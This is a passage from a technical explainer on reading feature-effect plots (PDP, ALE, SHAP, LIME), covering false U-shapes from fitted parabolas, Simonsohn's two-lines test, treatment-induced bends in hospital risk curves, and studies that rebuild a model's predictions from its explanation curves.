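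To choose promising starting points, EAGGA fits a small decision tree to each feature on part of the data and computes the rank correlation between the feature and the tree's predictions. It repeats this ten times and averages the results. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the values, so it is high for a saturating effect as well as a linear one. It is close to zero for a symmetrical U, as it is for a feature with no effect.

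The researchers tested EAGGA with XGBoost on 20 classification tasks, giving each method eight hours on one processor. They compared it with ordinary XGBoost, a random forest, a penalised linear model and an explainable boosting machine, an additive model made of many small trees plus a few interactions. On all 20 tasks, EAGGA's models covered a wider range of good trade-offs than the four competitors' models combined. In 40% of runs on average, EAGGA found a model that was at least as good as ordinary XGBoost on all four criteria and better on at least one. It did the same against the random forest in 81% of runs.

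The counting method helps EAGGA here. Ordinary XGBoost and the random forest have no monotonicity constraints, so every feature they use counts as non-monotone, even though some of the curves may never turn. Schneider and colleagues defend this by arguing that monotonicity is usually a strict requirement in practice, and an effect that merely happens to rise doesn't satisfy it.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

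Recent proposals still mix strength, curvature and direction. Najafi and colleagues score non-linearity by the average size of the second derivative. In one test, age scored 6.00, by far the highest of any feature, while SHAP ranked it as moderately important. They read a high score as a sign of either diminishing returns or a U, but the score can't separate the two because it ignores the slope and the sign of the second derivative. It also depends on units. Measuring age in decades instead of years multiplies the second derivative by 100, so scores are comparable only if all the features are on a common scale.

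The ALE-based importance scores in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, mentioned earlier for bicycle rentals, include a separate score for each pairwise interaction, with both main effects removed. The main-effect score has the same limitation as the spread of a PDP.

*Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) uses random forests to study how properties of a text relate to the intrinsic dimension of a language model's internal representations, roughly the number of directions in which they vary around a point. It uses five-fold cross-validation, training each forest on four fifths of the data and computing the ALE curves on the remaining fifth, which guards against curves that only reflect overfitting. It summarises each curve by subtracting its height at the feature's 10th percentile from its height at the 90th.

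This difference shows direction and size, but it is zero for the parabola between −1 and 1 because the heights at −0.8 and 0.8 are equal. It always equals the total rise along the curve minus the total fall. Reporting the rise and fall separately would take one more number per feature and would reveal the U shape. For the parabola, both are 0.64, while the saturating curve between 0 and 2 has a rise of 0.8 and no fall.

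## Diminishing returns mistaken for a U-shape

The logarithm of x rises more and more slowly as x grows, but it never falls. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 100, the parabola that fits log x best is

1.27 + 0.08x − 0.0005x²

Suppose the true effect is log x and x is spread evenly between 0 and 100. The least-squares parabola has slope 0.08 − 0.001x, so it peaks at x = 80. Between 80 and 100, the parabola drops by 0.20 while log x rises by 0.22. The parabola still fits well, explaining 89% of the variance of log x, compared with 75% for a straight line. With enough rows, its squared term will be statistically significant. An analyst who takes this as proof of an inverted U will advise against values above 80, even though increasing x still helps there.

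The error arises because a parabola bends equally everywhere. The logarithm bends sharply near 0 and hardly at all near 100, so a parabola that follows the sharp bend on the left has to keep bending on the right. A significant squared term shows that a curve fits better than a straight line, but it doesn't show that the curve changes direction.

This mistake matters because claims of a U-shape are common. Kostyshak (2017), in *Non-Parametric Testing of U-Shaped Relationships*, found terms such as "U-shape" in at least 80% of the issues two leading economics journals published over a decade. Researchers mostly test for the shape with a squared term.

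### Slopes at both ends

Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, keep the parabola but test its slope at each end of the data. The slope of α + βx + γx² is β + 2γx. To test for an inverted U:

1. Fit the parabola, along with any control variables.
2. Compute the slope at the smallest and at the largest x in the data.
3. Test whether the left slope is above zero and, separately, whether the right slope is below zero.
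4. Conclude that there is an inverted U only if both tests are significant.

For a U, the signs are reversed. At the 5% level, the test is equivalent to checking that a 90% confidence interval for the turning point lies entirely inside the range of the data.

Their example is the Kuznets curve, the hypothesis that inequality first rises and then falls as a country gets richer. In 232 observations from 29 countries, the evidence that the relationship is curved was stronger than the evidence that inequality eventually falls. The squared term was 2.89 standard errors from zero. The slope was clearly positive at the lowest income, but at the highest it was only 1.85 standard errors below zero (p ≈ 0.03). The estimated peak was at an income of about $5,400 per person, with an interval from $1,700 to $14,500.

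Lind and Mehlum also read seven articles in the *American Economic Review* that had looked for U-shapes since 2001. None used the full test, and one reported an inverted U without calculating where it peaked.

The test allows for uncertainty in the parabola's coefficients, but it assumes that a parabola, or another formula chosen in advance, is the right kind of curve. It therefore fails on the logarithm. The fitted parabola's slope is 0.08 at x = 0 and −0.02 at x = 100. With 1,000 rows and noise as large as the spread of log x, the slope at x = 100 would be about four standard errors below zero, and the test would wrongly find an inverted U.

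### Two lines in place of a parabola

Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, replaces the parabola with two straight lines, one for low values of x and one for high values. The hard part is choosing where to split the data. The procedure, which the R function *twolines* carries out, is as follows:

1. Fit a flexible smooth curve and find its most extreme point inside the range of x.
2. Mark the stretch around this point where the curve is nearly flat, within one standard error of the extreme.
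3. Split the data in the middle of this stretch, fit a line on each side, and divide each slope by its standard error.
4. Move the split towards the side with the stronger result, so that the weaker line gets more data.
5. Fit both lines again. Conclude that there is a U-shape only if the slopes have opposite signs and both are significant.

Simonsohn calls the fourth step the Robin Hood procedure because it shifts data from the stronger line to the weaker one. If the left slope is 6 standard errors from zero and the right slope is 2, the split moves to the 25th percentile of the x values in the flat stretch, since 2/(6 + 2) = 0.25.

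For log x with a split at 80, the slopes are about 0.038 and 0.011. Both are positive, so the test correctly finds no inverted U. The test uses only the average slope on each side of the split, so the lines don't need to fit the curve well.

In Simonsohn's simulations, Lind and Mehlum's version of the parabola test often found U-shapes where there were none. Its false-positive rate should have been 5% but reached 100% under realistic conditions. The more common check of whether the squared term is significant does even worse. Fitting a parabola can also miss a real U-shape, however large the sample. Of the ways to split the data for the two-lines test, the Robin Hood procedure detected real U-shapes most often.

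### Basketball talent, AI use and patents

A 2014 paper in *Psychological Science* reported that basketball teams win more games as their share of top players grows, but only up to a point, after which they win fewer. Nelson and Simonsohn (2014), in *Thirty-somethings are Shrinking and Other U-Shaped Challenges*, proposed an early version of the two-lines test, which split the data at the parabola's peak. After Nelson and Simonsohn contacted them, the basketball researchers offered to run the test on their own data. The second slope was significantly negative for basketball (p = 0.026) but not for soccer (p = 0.53).

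The basketball result didn't hold up either. In *Never Too Much*, Gula, Vaci and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the data, 297 team records from ten seasons. The parabola peaked at a talent share of 52%, but only 27 records lay beyond the peak, and the slope above the Robin Hood split was flat. They then collected 1,417 records from 64 seasons. The squared term was again significant, but only 13 records lay beyond the peak, and the slope above the split was now significantly positive. Even among the most talented teams, an extra ten percentage points of talent went with about three more percentage points of wins. In nearly all their analyses, a curve with diminishing returns, usually a logarithm, fitted better than the parabola.

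Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, found the same problem in a study of AI and creativity. 188 workers rated how much they used generative AI on a scale from 1 to 7, and their supervisors rated their creativity. The study published a parabola that rose and then fell, and concluded that moderate use is best. The two-lines test found no significant U-shape (p = 0.81).

Simonsohn traced the downturn to workers at the low end of the scale. About 38% of the workers had AI-use scores between 1 and 2, where creativity rose steeply, and fewer than 10% had scores between 6 and 7. Fitting the steep rise among the many light users forced the parabola to fall among the few heavy ones. When Simonsohn removed the workers with scores below 2, the downturn disappeared, although every heavy user was still in the data. Simonsohn also simulated creativity scores that always rose with AI use. The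 more steeply they rose at the low end, the more the fitted parabola fell at the high end.

Some inverted U-shapes hold up under this kind of scrutiny. A 2005 study by Philippe Aghion and colleagues reported that industries with a moderate level of competition produce the most patents. Nelson and Simonsohn confirmed a negative second slope in its data. In *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation*, Gelman (2025) instead fitted a hinge, two straight lines joined by a smooth bend. Both slopes are free, so the curve can keep rising, level off or turn down. After adjustments for industry and year, the right-hand slope was negative in all 4,000 simulated draws from the fitted model.

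Gelman concluded that the original researchers had been somewhat lucky to find a real pattern with an unsuitable curve. The pattern depends on adjusting for industry, since without that adjustment the squared term was less than one standard error from zero. Gelman also doubts that patent counts measure innovation well, and testing the shape of the curve can't resolve that question.

### Objections to the two-lines test

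Soon after Simonsohn presented the test as the first valid one for U-shapes, Yair Heller found a case in which it gave false positives about 20% of the time. The data were much noisier in a flat part of the curve than elsewhere. Ordinary standard errors assume the same noise everywhere, so they were too small for the flat part, and a chance slope there looked significant. Simonsohn fixed this with robust standard errors, which don't make that assumption. In a March 2026 post on Data Colada, he argues that researchers always need them.

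Gelman (2017), in *Post-publication review succeeds again!*, praised this exchange but rejected the framework of hypothesis tests and false-positive rates behind it. Dean Eckles objected in the comments that the test rested on heuristic arguments and simulations, without a proof. Heller's example shows why a proof matters, since simulations can only cover situations somebody has thought of.

Another objection is that real effects have no sudden break, so the two lines should meet. Simonsohn replies that forcing them to meet makes each slope depend on the data on the other side, which can produce many false positives. Splines and other flexible curves describe the data better, and Simonsohn recommends them for plotting. But whether they show a U can depend on how much the analyst smooths them.

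The test is also easy to misread when it fails, because a second slope that isn't significant may mean either that the effect levels off or that too few rows lie beyond the turn to detect a fall. The basketball records from 64 seasons avoided this ambiguity because the second slope was significantly positive. Other tests, such as the one in *Testing nonparametric shape restrictions* (2019), assume a U and look for evidence against it. Kostyshak's version measures how much one must smooth the data before the curve has a single valley and no peaks. If it takes a lot of smoothing, the data probably don't follow a U.

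### Refitting the model

Machine learning models are more flexible than parabolas, but their plots can also show false turns. A decision tree fitted to y = log x predicts the average outcome in each leaf, so its predictions can fall as x increases only if the outcomes are noisy. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the last leaf has five rows, that leaf's average is typically off by about 0.45, twice the rise in log x between 80 and 100.

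A downturn in a PDP may therefore exist only in the fitted model, or also in the population the data came from, or also in the causal process that produced the outcomes. We can easily check whether it exists in the model by computing more predictions around the turn. But a significance test on those predictions would be meaningless, because they contain no noise and we can generate enough of them to make even a trivial dip significant. The two-lines test should use real outcomes, preferably from rows that the model hasn't seen.

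To find out whether the turn exists in the population, we have to refit the model on different samples, as Okoli does for ALE curves. Molnar and colleagues simulated an outcome that didn't depend on the first of ten features and trained a random forest on 100 rows. They compared ten PDPs of that forest, each computed from different rows, with the PDPs of ten forests trained on new samples. Only the second set shows how much the curve varies with the training sample.

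In practice there is only one data set, so we have to resample it. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021) work out how to do this in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance to the Data Generating Process*:

1. Train the model on a random part of the rows and compute its PDP on the rest, always with the same grid.
2. Repeat this m times with new random splits.
3. At each grid value, compute the mean and the standard deviation of the m curves.
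4. Draw a band around the mean. Its half-width is the standard deviation times √(1/m + held-out rows/training rows), times a factor of about 2 for 95% confidence.

The second term under the root corrects for overlap between the training sets, which makes the curves more alike than curves fitted to new data would be. With 15 refits, each trained on 63% of the rows, this term makes the band about three times as wide.

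The band can hide a turn or suggest one that isn't there. Suppose five refits give heights of 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 at 20 °C and, in the same order, 9, 11, 13, 15 and 17 at 30 °C. The two ranges overlap almost completely, but every curve falls by 1. It's better to compute the drop within each refit and look at how it varies. The two temperatures should be the same for all refits, because any noisy curve falls from its own highest point.

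A narrow uncertainty band can also surround a false turn. A parabola refitted to new samples of log x would peak near 80 almost every time. Refitting the same type of model can't reveal this bias, so it helps to compare different types, such as a model constrained to only rise. If the constrained model predicts held-out rows beyond the turn just as well, the data give little support for the fall.

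There are often few rows beyond the turn. A plot of the feature's distribution shows how many, and Simonsohn's trick of removing the dense end and refitting shows whether those rows alone are enough to produce the turn.

### Asthma and the treatment effect

A turn can pass all these checks and still mislead readers about cause and effect. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. The neural network was the most accurate, but a simpler model that produced readable rules from the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment more than offset the added risk from asthma. If a hospital had used the prediction to send these patients home, they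 would have lost the treatment that kept their risk low.

The researchers decided against using the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the data in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) with an additive model that also included some interactions between pairs of features. It was as accurate as the best black boxes they tried, and its plots showed the effect of asthma, so experts could correct it. In a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana called it dangerous to use models in health care that nobody understands, however accurate they are.

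Asthma is a yes-or-no feature, so its estimated effect can have the wrong sign but not a false curve. For a measurement such as a blood test, treatment can create an inverted U. Suppose a patient's risk of dying without treatment is 2% times their test result, and treatment brings the risk to 8% whatever the result. Doctors should therefore treat everyone above 4. In the first hospital, they treat everyone at 6 or above. In the second, the share they treat rises gradually from none at 4 to everyone at 8.

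| Test result | Risk without treatment | Observed risk, strict cut-off at 6 | Share treated, gradual rule | Observed risk, gradual rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| 4 | 8% | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% | 25% | 9.5% |
| 6 | 12% | 8% | 50% | 10% |
| 7 | 14% | 8% | 75% | 9.5% |
| 8 | 16% | 8% | 100% | 8% |
| 10 | 20% | 8% | 100% | 8% |

The untreated risk is a straight line. In the first hospital, the observed risk climbs to nearly 12% and then drops suddenly to 8%. In the second, it follows an inverted U that peaks at 6. A model trained on either hospital's records would learn the bend correctly, and more data would only make it clearer.

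### Round numbers in hospital data

Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, searched for such bends in real records. They simulated eight combinations of treatment benefits and treatment rules, similar to the two hospitals above, and found that the observed risk either jumped suddenly or changed direction. They then trained additive models on patient data and tested each curve for jumps, by comparing how well it explained the deaths with and without the jump, and for changes of direction, by looking for places where the slope switched sign.

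In pneumonia data from 1989, the risk of death rose steeply as blood urea nitrogen went from 30 to 40 mg/dL and then stayed flat up to 80. Lengerich and colleagues think a change in treatment at around 40 is a more likely explanation than biological saturation, because untreated risk should keep rising smoothly. In the same data, the risk fell when creatinine, another waste product that the kidneys remove, was above 5 mg/dL, a level that indicates advanced kidney disease.

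They also compared three versions of MIMIC, a collection of intensive care records that spans decades at a single hospital system. For blood sodium, risk was lowest in the healthy range of 135 to 145 mEq/L and rose on both sides, a U that doctors would expect. But in all three versions, risk fell again above 150, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than those at 145. In the oldest data, risk also jumped at ages 50, 55 and 60. These jumps are smoother in the newer data, though a jump at 80 remains.

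The creatinine pattern is stronger in the newest version, where risk peaks at 3.5 mg/dL and then falls sharply. The widely used APACHE II score, which rates how ill intensive care patients are, has a threshold at exactly 3.5 and is based on the assumption that risk only goes up.

Treatment records support the explanation. Patients above the sodium threshold received more water and electrolytes, and continuous dialysis became more common where the creatinine curve fell. If treatment causes the fall, giving it to patients with somewhat lower creatinine might save lives. The records can't prove that it does, because the groups may differ in other ways. For example, people with very high creatinine may have lived with kidney failure for years, while a moderate rise can signal sudden organ failure, which is often more dangerous.

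### When a PDP shows cause and effect

Zhao and Hastie, in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (2021), set out when we can read a PDP as the effect of changing a feature in the real world. They noticed that Friedman's formula for partial dependence is the same as the back-door adjustment that Judea Pearl developed for estimating causal effects from observational data. The two give the same answer under these conditions:

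- The model predicts well enough to be close to the true average outcome for each combination of features.
- None of the other features is a consequence of the feature in the plot.
- The other features block every back-door path, meaning every connection between the feature and the outcome that runs through a common cause.

We can check the first condition on held-out data where there are enough rows. The other two require knowledge of how the data were generated, usually expressed as a causal diagram. More data or higher accuracy can't replace that knowledge.

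The debate about low blood pressure shows how the third condition can fail. If frailty explains the deaths at low pressures and the model has no measure of it, the PDP can curve upward at the low end even if low pressure is harmless. Kostyshak describes a similar case in surveys from 98 countries, where life satisfaction is U-shaped in age. Much of the U comes from people becoming more satisfied with their finances later in life. Financial satisfaction is partly a consequence of age, so including it as a feature violates the second condition if we want the whole effect of getting older. Including it is useful if we want to know how much of the U remains after accounting for it.

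The same choice applies to dialysis in the creatinine curve. If the model leaves dialysis out and there are no other common causes, the PDP shows how risk changes with creatinine in hospitals that treat patients as these did. It can't show what would happen to a patient with a creatinine level of 6 whose doctors withheld dialysis because the model rated the risk as low. To estimate that, the model needs dialysis as a feature, everything that influences both the doctors' decision and the patient's survival, and enough untreated patients at that level. If doctors follow the dialysis threshold strictly, there are no such patients, and the model can only extrapolate.

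## Rebuilding a model's predictions from its explanations

Refitting and causal reasoning help us judge a single bend, but we may also want to know how well a whole set of curves describes a model, and whether it matters which method drew them. If the curves show how the model uses its features, reading a new row's effects off the plots and adding them up should give a number close to the model's prediction. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, published by Jacob Selbæk and Hugo Hammer in September 2026, is a large test of this idea.

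In the earlier model f = x₁² + x₁x₂, the two features are independent and evenly spread between −1 and 1. The model's average prediction is 1/3, and its centred PDPs are x₁² − 1/3 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The rebuilt prediction is therefore 1/3 + (x₁² − 1/3) + 0 = x₁². For a row with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1, this gives 0.25, but the model predicts 0.75. Over all rows, the rebuilt predictions account for 44% of the variance in the model's predictions (R² = 0.44).

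### From scores to curves

Selbæk and Hammer used 13 public data sets with between 270 and 8,192 rows, including the Boston house prices and two sets of wine ratings. They added nine simulated designs with eight features each, controlling the interactions and the correlation between features. On each data set they trained a random forest, boosted trees, a neural network and a support vector machine, repeating this for 20 random splits. They computed the explanations on 75% of the rows and compared the rebuilt predictions with the model's own on the remaining 25%.

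PDPs and ALE plots are already curves. SHAP and LIME give a separate set of scores for each row, which the researchers turned into curves as follows:

1. Compute the scores for a sample of training rows.
2. For LIME, whose coefficients are slopes, multiply each coefficient by the distance between the row's feature value and the feature's average.
3. Sort the rows by the feature, cut them into 20 groups of about equal size, and average the feature values and the scores in each group.
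4. Join the resulting points with straight lines and shift the curve so that it averages zero.

For SHAP, the result is a line through the middle of the dependence plot. For LIME, the conversion can get the curve's height wrong. With narrow windows, LIME's slopes for the parabola x² were −1.6, 0 and 1.6 at −0.8, 0 and 0.8. Step 2 turns them into 1.28, 0 and 1.28. These values form a U with its lowest point in the right place, but it is twice as tall as the real one.

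The researchers then add the curves unchanged and fit only the overall level. A flexible second model trained on the curves might score higher, but it could learn things that the explanation doesn't contain. They also warn against predicting a new row by averaging the SHAP totals of nearby training rows. A row's SHAP values always add up to its prediction minus the average prediction, so this method only averages the neighbours' predictions, and invented SHAP values with the same totals would score just as well.

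### Why summed PDPs are hard to beat

When the features are independent, no other sum of one-feature curves comes closer to the model, in average squared error, than the sum of its PDPs. Selbæk and Hammer prove this, and the idea takes four steps:

1. If the features are independent, rows with x₁ = 0.5 have the same mix of other feature values as all the other rows. The height of the PDP at 0.5 is therefore the model's average prediction among those rows.
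2. Subtract the average prediction and all the centred PDPs from the model's predictions. Among rows with x₁ = 0.5, what remains averages zero, because the PDP for x₁ has removed that group's average and the other PDPs average zero within the group. The same is true for every value of every feature.
3. A remainder that averages zero at every value of x₁ is uncorrelated with any function of x₁. It is therefore uncorrelated with any sum of one-feature functions.
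4. If we now change the curves, the change is a sum of this kind. It can't cancel any of the remainder, so it only adds to the error.

In the example, the remainder is x₁x₂, and its average square is 0.111. Adding 0.5x₂ to the rebuilt prediction raises this average to 0.194. The remainder consists entirely of interactions. Its share of the variance is the interaction strength from the section on curvature, calculated with PDPs instead of ALE curves.

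With dependent features, the proof fails at its first step, because the rows with x₁ = 0.5 no longer have a typical mix of other values. For Apley and Zhu's f = x₁x₂, with a correlation of 0.9 between x₁ and x₂, both PDPs are flat, so the rebuilt prediction is a constant and its R² is 0. Yet the best additive summary has an R² of 0.99, because x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal and their product is close to x₁².

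Predictions rebuilt from this model's U-shaped ALE curves reach 0.98, and SHAP does equally well. The SHAP value of x₁ is (x₁x₂ − 0.9)/2, and averaging it over rows with the same x₁ gives exactly the ALE curve. Because the average is taken over real rows, it reflects how the features vary together, which a PDP ignores.

### Results on real data

The table gives the average R² on the 13 real data sets. For the middle column, the researchers shuffled the heights of each curve along its feature. For the last, they multiplied each curve by a coefficient fitted to the model's predictions on the training rows.

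| Method | Curves as they are | Shuffled curves | One fitted coefficient per curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

SHAP beat PDP on 12 of the 13 data sets, with a statistically significant average lead of 0.096. PDP and ALE did not differ significantly (p = 0.78). The researchers suspect that avoiding extrapolation helps ALE but interactions hurt it, though they didn't test this. PDP beat SHAP on all five simulated designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average, as expected from the theorem.

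The last column matters most for judging shapes. A positive coefficient stretches or shrinks a curve without moving its turning points. These coefficients cut SHAP's lead over PDP from 0.096 to 0.018, so most of the lead came from the heights of the curves. LIME gained the most because its default settings shrink its slopes, which makes its curves too flat.

Shuffling the heights of a curve doesn't change their standard deviation, so an importance score based on the curve's spread would stay the same. But every method's R² fell below zero, which is worse than predicting the model's average for every row. Rebuilding the predictions therefore depends on the curve's shape. LIME's R² fell least because its curves are nearly flat, and a nearly flat curve adds little error even when it is wrong.

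The researchers also tested whether SHAP's result came from the grouping step rather than from the SHAP values. They grouped the model's predictions directly, which produces the conditional averages that Apley and Zhu call M plots. With fitted coefficients, these curves had an R² of 0.781, lower than PDP, ALE and SHAP. The differences are small, and the one between M plots and ALE wasn't significant at the 5% level (p = 0.08).

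Some other measures of explanation quality fail to detect a shuffled curve. Infidelity, which compares attribution scores with the changes in prediction when inputs change slightly at random, ranked the intact explanation above the shuffled one only 35% of the time. Two measures that favor explanations concentrated on a few features did so 28% and 29% of the time. The R² of the rebuilt predictions did so 99.5% of the time, about the same as an established measure called faithfulness correlation.

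### A check for dependence

If the features are independent, the theorem implies that the best coefficient for every PDP is 1, so fitting coefficients should not help on new rows. Selbæk and Hammer propose treating any gain as a sign of dependence. This check needs only one extra regression, and they tested it on the simulated designs. The table shows the percentage increase in R² from fitting the coefficients. The first row covers five designs with different amounts of interaction.

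| Correlation between features | Boosted trees | Neural network | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 to 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.3 | −4.1 to −1.5 | −0.4 to 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 4.8 | 18.0 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| 0.85 | 7.1 | 59.0 | 3.9 | 38.0 |

The gain generally rises with the correlation, but its size has to be interpreted separately for each type of model. A gain of 1% is unremarkable for boosted trees but would be a clear signal for a random forest, whose starting point is below zero. The researchers think the neural network and the support vector machine gain most because their predictions can be far off outside the data, whereas a tree can only return values it learned from real rows. They haven't tested this explanation.

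On the paper's real data, fitting coefficients raised the average R² of the PDPs from 0.702 to 0.805, a gain of about 15%. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that, at correlations typical of real data, leaving the coefficients at 1 lowers R² by only 1% to 2%.

The check can also miss dependence entirely. This is harmless if the model is additive, because its PDPs are then correct however strongly the features are correlated, so fitting coefficients gains nothing. But for f = x₁x₂ with a correlation of 0.9, both PDPs are flat and no coefficient can improve them. The gain is again zero, although the PDPs miss almost everything that an additive summary could show.

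### What the test can't show

When features are correlated, a high R² doesn't guarantee that any single curve has the right shape, because the sum of the curves can be nearly right even if each curve is wrong. In Apley and Zhu's simulation, the small tree's PDPs for x₁ and x₂ together rise by 0.95 between 0.2 and 0.8 instead of 1.2, a shortfall of about a fifth, but the PDP for x₁ alone misses four fifths of that feature's effect.

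Comparing the curves one at a time can reveal differences between methods whose summed curves reproduce a model's predictions equally well. Heiß and colleagues simulated the function x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂ with a correlation of 0.9 between x₁ and x₂, and compared each plot of a fitted model with the same kind of plot for the true function. For XGBoost trained on 1,250 rows, the average squared error for x₁ was 0.28 with the PDP and 0.016 with the ALE plot. For a spline model that already contained the right kinds of terms, the error was 0.005 with the PDP and 0.002 with the ALE plot, so the PDP's larger error for XGBoost came mostly from XGBoost's predictions outside the training data.

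The settings in Selbæk and Hammer could also affect the ranking. They used 25 grid points for PDPs and 20 intervals or groups for the other methods, and didn't try other numbers. A narrow spike would disappear from all four sets of curves. They explained classifiers on the probability scale, where a model that is additive in log-odds has interactions, so the scale may account for part of what the curves leave unexplained. Log-odds caused other problems because forests often predict a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which has infinite log-odds. After the researchers capped these values, one data set had an R² of −2.11.

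The researchers also removed the MAGIC telescope data set. For the support vector machine trained on it, the summed PDPs were so much worse than a constant prediction that this one result dominated the averages. They admit that this was the clearest real example of the failure their theorem describes. The published average for PDP is therefore better than it would be with all the data.

An average score gives little information about how easily a curve can change. In *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (2024), Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues derive bounds on how far PDPs and ALE plots can shift when the data or the model changes.

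### Fitting the curves directly

We can also choose the curves to match the model as closely as possible by training an additive model on the black box's predictions instead of the true outcomes. *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) does this for neural networks on five data sets and compares the fitted curves with summed PDPs and with SHAP values averaged at each feature value.

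The fitted curves came closest to the network's predictions on all five data sets. On a loan data set, their root mean squared error was 1.7, compared with 3.9 for PDPs and 4.8 for SHAP. On the MAGIC data it was 1.8, compared with 3.2 for PDPs and 2.2 for SHAP. PDPs again did worst on MAGIC, although the model was a neural network rather than a support vector machine. On the other three data sets, PDPs and SHAP were nearly level. SHAP's lead in the 2026 study therefore does not hold in general.

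Fitted curves would reveal the failure that the dependence check misses, because for f = x₁x₂ they would reach an R² of 0.99 while the PDPs stay at 0. *midr* (2025) also fits an additive summary to the model, and recommends smoothing SHAP dependence plots when using them as curves. But when features are correlated, a fitted curve can show a bend that belongs to another feature. In hourly bicycle data, Tan and colleagues doubled the number of rentals at temperatures between 15 and 18 and retrained the network. A bump appeared in the curves for both temperature and "feeling temperature", which have a correlation of 0.99.

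In a credit data set, 16 features were supposed to move the prediction in only one direction, and the fitted curves showed 15 of them doing so. The exception was the number of months since a customer last opened an account. The prediction rose with this feature when it should have fallen, and PDPs and SHAP also showed this rise. When Tan and colleagues changed the feature in the network's input, the prediction rose for 70% of customers. All the methods had therefore found the right direction on average, but their averaged curves could not show that the prediction did not rise for the other 30%.

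Explanation methods can also be tested on models whose feature effects are known. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) tested several methods on additive models trained on real data, and SHAP had the smallest errors for every data set and model, often by several orders of magnitude. If such a model has no interactions, exact SHAP values and exact PDPs trace the same curve, so a gap that large between them would have to come from how the software estimates them. The earlier *VINE* measured how much information plots carry and found that ICE plots did far better than PDPs on a diabetes data set. It suggested correlated features as a cause, but interactions would have the same effect, because ICE plots keep them and PDPs average them away.

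### Do the curves predict well enough to replace the model?

Selbæk and Hammer also compared the rebuilt predictions with the actual outcomes on the eight of the 13 data sets that have yes-or-no outcomes. They used the AUC, which applies only to such outcomes and is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The black boxes averaged 0.917. SHAP's curves scored 0.895, PDP's 0.890, ALE's 0.870 and LIME's 0.845. A linear regression on the raw features scored 0.883, better than ALE and LIME, and an additive model trained on the outcomes scored 0.900.

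They take this as mild support for using a black box with explanations, against Cynthia Rudin's argument that high-stakes decisions call for models people can understand directly. Their argument is that a black box keeps the extra accuracy and its explanations lose little of what an additive model would have shown. But the curves don't explain the extra accuracy, because the researchers attribute it to interactions, which the curves leave out. The additive model's curves show everything that model does.

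### Tests with people

For a data set on spam, the 2026 test required adding up 57 curves, which a computer can do easily but a person can't. Other researchers have asked people to make the predictions. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) had participants guess a model's output before and after seeing explanations, and also guess how the output would change for altered inputs. LIME improved both kinds of guess for data in tables. Participants gave high ratings to an explanation that combined several methods, but it didn't clearly help them predict, so ratings are a poor substitute for testing people's predictions.

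*Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018), a later version of the work on fitted curves, reports a test of whether people notice the shape of a feature's effect. Fifty people with some training in machine learning or a related field each saw one description of a network that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. They had to describe the effect of the hour, which peaks in the morning and late afternoon, and work out how predicted rentals at 11 o'clock change when the temperature rises from 15 to 20.

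| Description | Described the peaks | Worked out the change |
|---|---|---|
| Curves for five features | 9 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Decision tree, four levels | 0 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Curves for two features | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Decision tree, two levels | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Linear equation, two features | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Five rules | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The groups are small, but the difference in the first column is unlikely to be due to chance. Everyone who saw the linear equation said that rentals increase with the hour, which is what its single coefficient shows. Most readers of the larger tree described one hump in the afternoon. People with the curves did much worse when they needed an exact number, because they had to read two heights off an axis and subtract them. Four of the 12 people with five curves also spotted an error in the data, where demand for spring and winter had been swapped,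 compared with one of the 12 with the larger tree.

In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) had 20 people, half of them beginners, produce and interpret three kinds of explanation in a no-code program. All 20 succeeded with permutation importance, 18 with a PDP and 16 with SHAP values for a single prediction. Beginners were more satisfied with the explanations than experts, who more often found them incomplete. The study didn't test whether participants could tell a U-shaped effect from a plateau on a PDP.

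Curves with many bends take more effort to read. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked 57 people to rate the mental effort of reading 144 plots from additive models. The number of kinks in a curve explained 86% of the variance in the ratings. This is a disadvantage for methods that follow a model closely. Tan and colleagues found that PDPs were often too smooth to be accurate, while fitted tree curves and averaged SHAP values were more jagged.
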